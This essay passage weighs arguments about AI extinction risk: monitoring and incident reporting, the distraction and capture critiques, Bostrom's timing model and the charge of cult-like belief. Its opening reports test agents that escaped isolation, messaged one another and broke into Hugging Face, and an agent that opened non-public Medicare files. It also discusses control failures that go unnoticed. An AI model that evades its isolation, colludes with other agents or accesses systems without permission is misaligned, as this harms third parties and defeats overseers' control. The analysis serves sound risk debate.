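In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had found a way to exchange messages.

People found this failure and survived it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. According to OpenAI's report, the attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. The report says that by 20 July OpenAI had concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then tightened its controls, and outside investigators studied the incident as they would a plane crash.

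But the agents did the damage during a test, before anyone had deployed them, so a slow rollout to hospitals and banks would not have prevented it. The isolation that failed was also a kind of control that is supposed to work even if the AI isn't aligned. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that OpenAI had applied it badly and that better engineering would have contained the agents. OpenAI's broader pause in September suggests that its first repairs weren't enough.

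The other failure took much longer to find. In June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September. At the pace METR most recently estimated, the time horizon on checkable tasks would have grown by almost 80% in the three months from June to September.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to survive the failures of machines that are still too weak to defeat them, so neither incident refutes their argument. The incidents also don't show that a stronger machine's failure would be fatal. They are better evidence about monitoring, which can limit damage only if somebody notices the failure in time. Two months may be soon enough to close a hole in a database, but it would be far too late to stop a program copying itself to other computers. A system trying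 to hide would presumably take longer to catch, and nobody knows how many failures have gone unnoticed.

One remedy is faster reporting, which both camps had already asked for. In a joint statement in Asterisk, they called for information about safety incidents to flow quickly from the companies to the public. In the Medicare case, even the government whose files the agent had opened didn't hear about it until the month after OpenAI found out.

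## Whether worrying now does harm

Some critics object more to the effects of warning about superintelligence than to the beliefs behind the warnings. They think the warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, help the companies that build it, or delay inventions that would save lives. Even if the danger is real, warning about it could do more harm than good in any of these ways.

### Distraction from present harms

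*Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Today's risks include biased decisions, false information and lost privacy.

The claim is that present harms get less concern, money or legislation than they would have if nobody had talked about extinction. Showing that people talk a lot about extinction and that governments neglect present harms isn't enough to establish this, because both could be true without one causing the other.

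In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argues that worry about superintelligence could distract policymakers from the risks of existing AI. Governments could in theory deal with both, he says, but they have limited attention, money and political capital. The safety commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any that existed at the time. When Sam Altman testified to Congress that year, he proposed licences that were "not for what these models are capable of today", and brushed off questions about privacy and copyright.

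These examples show that a company can use talk of future dangers to change the subject, but not that Congress would otherwise have acted. Congress had failed to pass a general privacy law for years before anyone there was discussing superintelligence.

Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction claim into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives who want to regulate themselves, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws about the future. For each, they ask whether it is happening, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. They also point out that California's governor,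 Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risks.

They conclude that the claim is largely unsupported, though they accept there may be some trade-offs. For instance, cleaning biased material out of training data may do little to reduce the risk of extinction. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so readers may want to check the reasoning carefully. The reasoning mostly holds up, but the California example is weaker than it looks. Newsom could veto the bill only because legislators had already spent time passing it, and nobody knows what they would have done with that time.

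The evidence about public opinion is better. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, and in the third they rated all three.

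The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people still rated as more likely than extinction. In the second study, though, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest study.

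The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites these experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. The experiments don't fully support the essay's title. If the worries were complements, reading about extinction should also raise concern about immediate harms, and it clearly did so only in the first study. Hoes says more cautiously, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

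The experiments measured concern, not funding or legislation. A survey participant can worry about two things at once, but a minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose. Five headlines also can't show what years of coverage might do. Testing the claim about policy would require comparing budgets and laws in places where extinction got a lot of attention with those in similar places where it didn't.

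*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long. It tested messages on 1,063 people and recommends talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. If this is right, people who warn about extinction may be wasting their time, but they are probably not taking up much of the public's attention.

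Cegłowski also thinks worrying about AI risk distracts people. He compares the worriers to atomic scientists so absorbed by whether a test would ignite the atmosphere that they forgot they were building nuclear weapons. But by his own account, physicists at Los Alamos did check for this, and he calls it a legitimate concern. A few people did the calculation while everyone else did other work.

### Advertising and capture

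Critics also say that fear of AI benefits the people who sell it. One version is that the warnings are advertising, since a machine that could end civilisation sounds more than capable of routine office work. The other is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with openly available models. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI.

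Regulatory capture could certainly happen. O'Shaughnessy warns that requiring companies to get a licence before they train advanced models would make it hard for small firms and open-source developers to compete. If a licence cost $5 million, it would take 0.05% of the budget of a company spending $10 billion on AI, but half the budget of one spending $10 million. But LeCun's employer gave its models away, so it had an interest in opposing such rules.

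The suspicion returned in September 2026, when Amodei called for a slowdown around the time of Anthropic's stock-market listing and his rivals agreed with him. A slowdown could help a leading company stay ahead. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) reply in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that the executives may be trying to fool everyone and AI may still kill everyone.

A warning can serve the interests of the person giving it and still be true. Someone who sells fire insurance gains when people worry about fires, but this doesn't change how many houses burn down. The motive does affect how much we learn from the warning. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that AI is very dangerous, and that an executive would warn us 90% of the time whether it was or not. His warning should then neither raise nor lower our estimate. If he would still warn us 90% of the time when AI was very dangerous,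 but only 60% of the time when it wasn't, his warning should raise our estimate to about 14%.

The charge also explains only some of the warnings. Turing, Wiener and Good had no AI company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. In 2026 he called a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody really knew how to estimate it.

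The charge of capture would need evidence such as private messages in which executives doubted the danger they described in public, or a record of backing rules that hurt small rivals while fighting rules that bind themselves. Altman's proposal to license only future models is modest evidence for the charge. The bill Newsom vetoed is evidence against a simple version of it, because the bill targeted the largest models and so spared most small developers. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic cautiously supported an amended version. Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products, and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI in 2024 of using restrictive agreements to keep staff from telling regulators about safety problems. A company that wanted to advertise the danger would have little reason to keep staff from reporting it.

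### Luddites and safer cars

The oldest complaint is that worried people are afraid of technology. Russell quotes Oren Etzioni, who compared fear of killer robots to weavers throwing their shoes into mechanical looms, and said that when people don't know what a technology will do, "our fearful minds fill in the details". Russell answers that Turing, Wiener, Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Bill Gates all raised concerns, and they can hardly have done so out of ignorance. Calling for safety measures also doesn't make someone a Luddite, just as nuclear engineers aren't Luddites for saying that a reactor needs control rods.

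The comparison is also unfair to the Luddites. They were skilled textile workers who knew the machines well and broke them because they expected to lose their livelihoods, and many did lose them.

Mark Zuckerberg said that anyone who argues against AI is arguing against "safer cars that aren't going to have accidents" and against better diagnosis for the sick. Russell replies that nobody would be building AI if it had no benefits, so the danger exists only because the benefits are real. He adds that if people don't manage the risks "there will be no benefits". That is true if the result is extinction but too strong for smaller disasters, since nuclear power still supplied a lot of electricity after Chernobyl.

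Zuckerberg's examples don't need superintelligence. A program can read scans or brake for pedestrians without being able to outwit its owners, so someone could want such programs and still oppose building a superintelligence. The complaint is much more serious if only a superintelligence could bring some benefits soon.

### What delay costs

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that delaying superintelligence could do harm. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds it, and Bostrom replies that everyone now alive will also die if nobody does. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may do well to wait for a better surgeon, but could die while waiting.

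Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. His basic model assumes that:

- without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average
- if superintelligence goes well, its medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so about 1,400 years
- if it goes badly, everyone dies at once
- safety work lowers the chance of disaster by a fixed proportion each year.

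If the only choice were between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching would raise people's life expectancy as long as the chance of disaster, x, satisfied (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where 1,400 is the number of years they could expect to live after a safe launch and 40 is the number without a launch. That allows a risk of up to 97%. If the resulting medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom doesn't recommend taking a 97% risk, and he points out that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately.

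If people can choose when to launch, the best delay depends on the initial risk and on how fast safety work reduces it. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
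| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the risk is high and safety work is slow. In a more detailed version of this argument, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once there is a finished system to study. On that assumption, he often recommends building the system quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely.

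In the basic model, people should launch superintelligence once the risk that it kills everyone falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, m₁ is the rate with it, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, this threshold is about 19%.

That figure is so high partly because 2.5% of people die every year in the model. This gives the right average lifespan, but too many of the deaths come early. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk fell to about 6%. The nine-year delay in the table would become about 20 years, or somewhat less once we allow for aging.

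The results also depend on how much people care about the distant future. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best delay returns to zero. When safety work is fast, the best delays are short and change much less with these assumptions.

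Leaving out future generations makes an even bigger difference. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction. A reply, apparently his, in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says he wouldn't, all things considered, endorse looking only at existing people.

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people care about future generations and wouldn't accept anything like these risks for a chance of living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. The comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a patient risks only his own life and can refuse. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

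Bostrom's argument still shows that delay has downsides, and that a pause needs to achieve something to justify them. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving the work into secret military programmes or by coming so early that people refuse to pause again when it matters. He also says that his models don't support any particular policy by themselves.

But this argument counts against long delays, not against worrying. In the table, if the initial risk is 50%, raising the yearly reduction in that risk from 10% to 90% cuts the best delay from nine years to less than two, so better safety work would bring the benefits sooner. With a reduction of only 1% a year, the best delay is zero, but only because waiting achieves so little that people might as well take the 50% risk immediately.

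### The resemblance to a religion

In his talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski distinguishes between judging a strange claim by its arguments (the inside view) and by the people making it (the outside view). In his example, robed visitors come to your door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. They answer every question, and after an hour you can't find a flaw in their argument. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so he thinks you should still conclude that they are a cult.

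He thinks belief in superintelligence looks similar from the outside, with an all-powerful being that will either save or destroy us, several routes to immortality, an urgent need to act and a request for money. He also distrusts arguments that multiply tiny probabilities by trillions of future lives, because they can make any other problem seem unimportant.

The outside view is useful because clever people can argue for almost anything, and nearly everyone who has announced the end of the world has been wrong. It is reasonable to start out very doubtful. If one such warning in a hundred were right, evidence 50 times as likely if this warning is right as if it is wrong would raise the chance that it is right from 1% to about a third. A warning's resemblance to earlier false alarms is therefore no reason to ignore the evidence for it, even if that resemblance justifies starting at 1%.

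Some of the similarities between cults and people who worry about AI tell us little. Flood engineers also call their work urgent and ask for money. Cults should worry us because their members never change their minds and outsiders can't check their claims. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, by contrast, have moved their dates both later and earlier as evidence came in. In 2016 Cegłowski could fairly call AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment", but researchers have since tested whether models resist being shut down, and some of the results were reassuring. If outsiders can check the evidence for themselves, it matters little whether the people presenting it seem like a cult.

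Cegłowski makes a better point when he says that people who expect a machine to take over the world use this as a reason to take it over first, and he gives Altman as an example. Altman and Musk did help to found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what others might build, and some of its staff later left to found Anthropic for similar reasons. Haggstrom, who is much more worried than Cegłowski, similarly accuses Amodei of seeing himself as a superhero leading humanity to a glorious future.

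Worrying about superintelligence may already have done harm by helping to start the race that people with this worry now want to stop. How much harm depends on how fast Google and others would have developed AI without OpenAI, which nobody knows.
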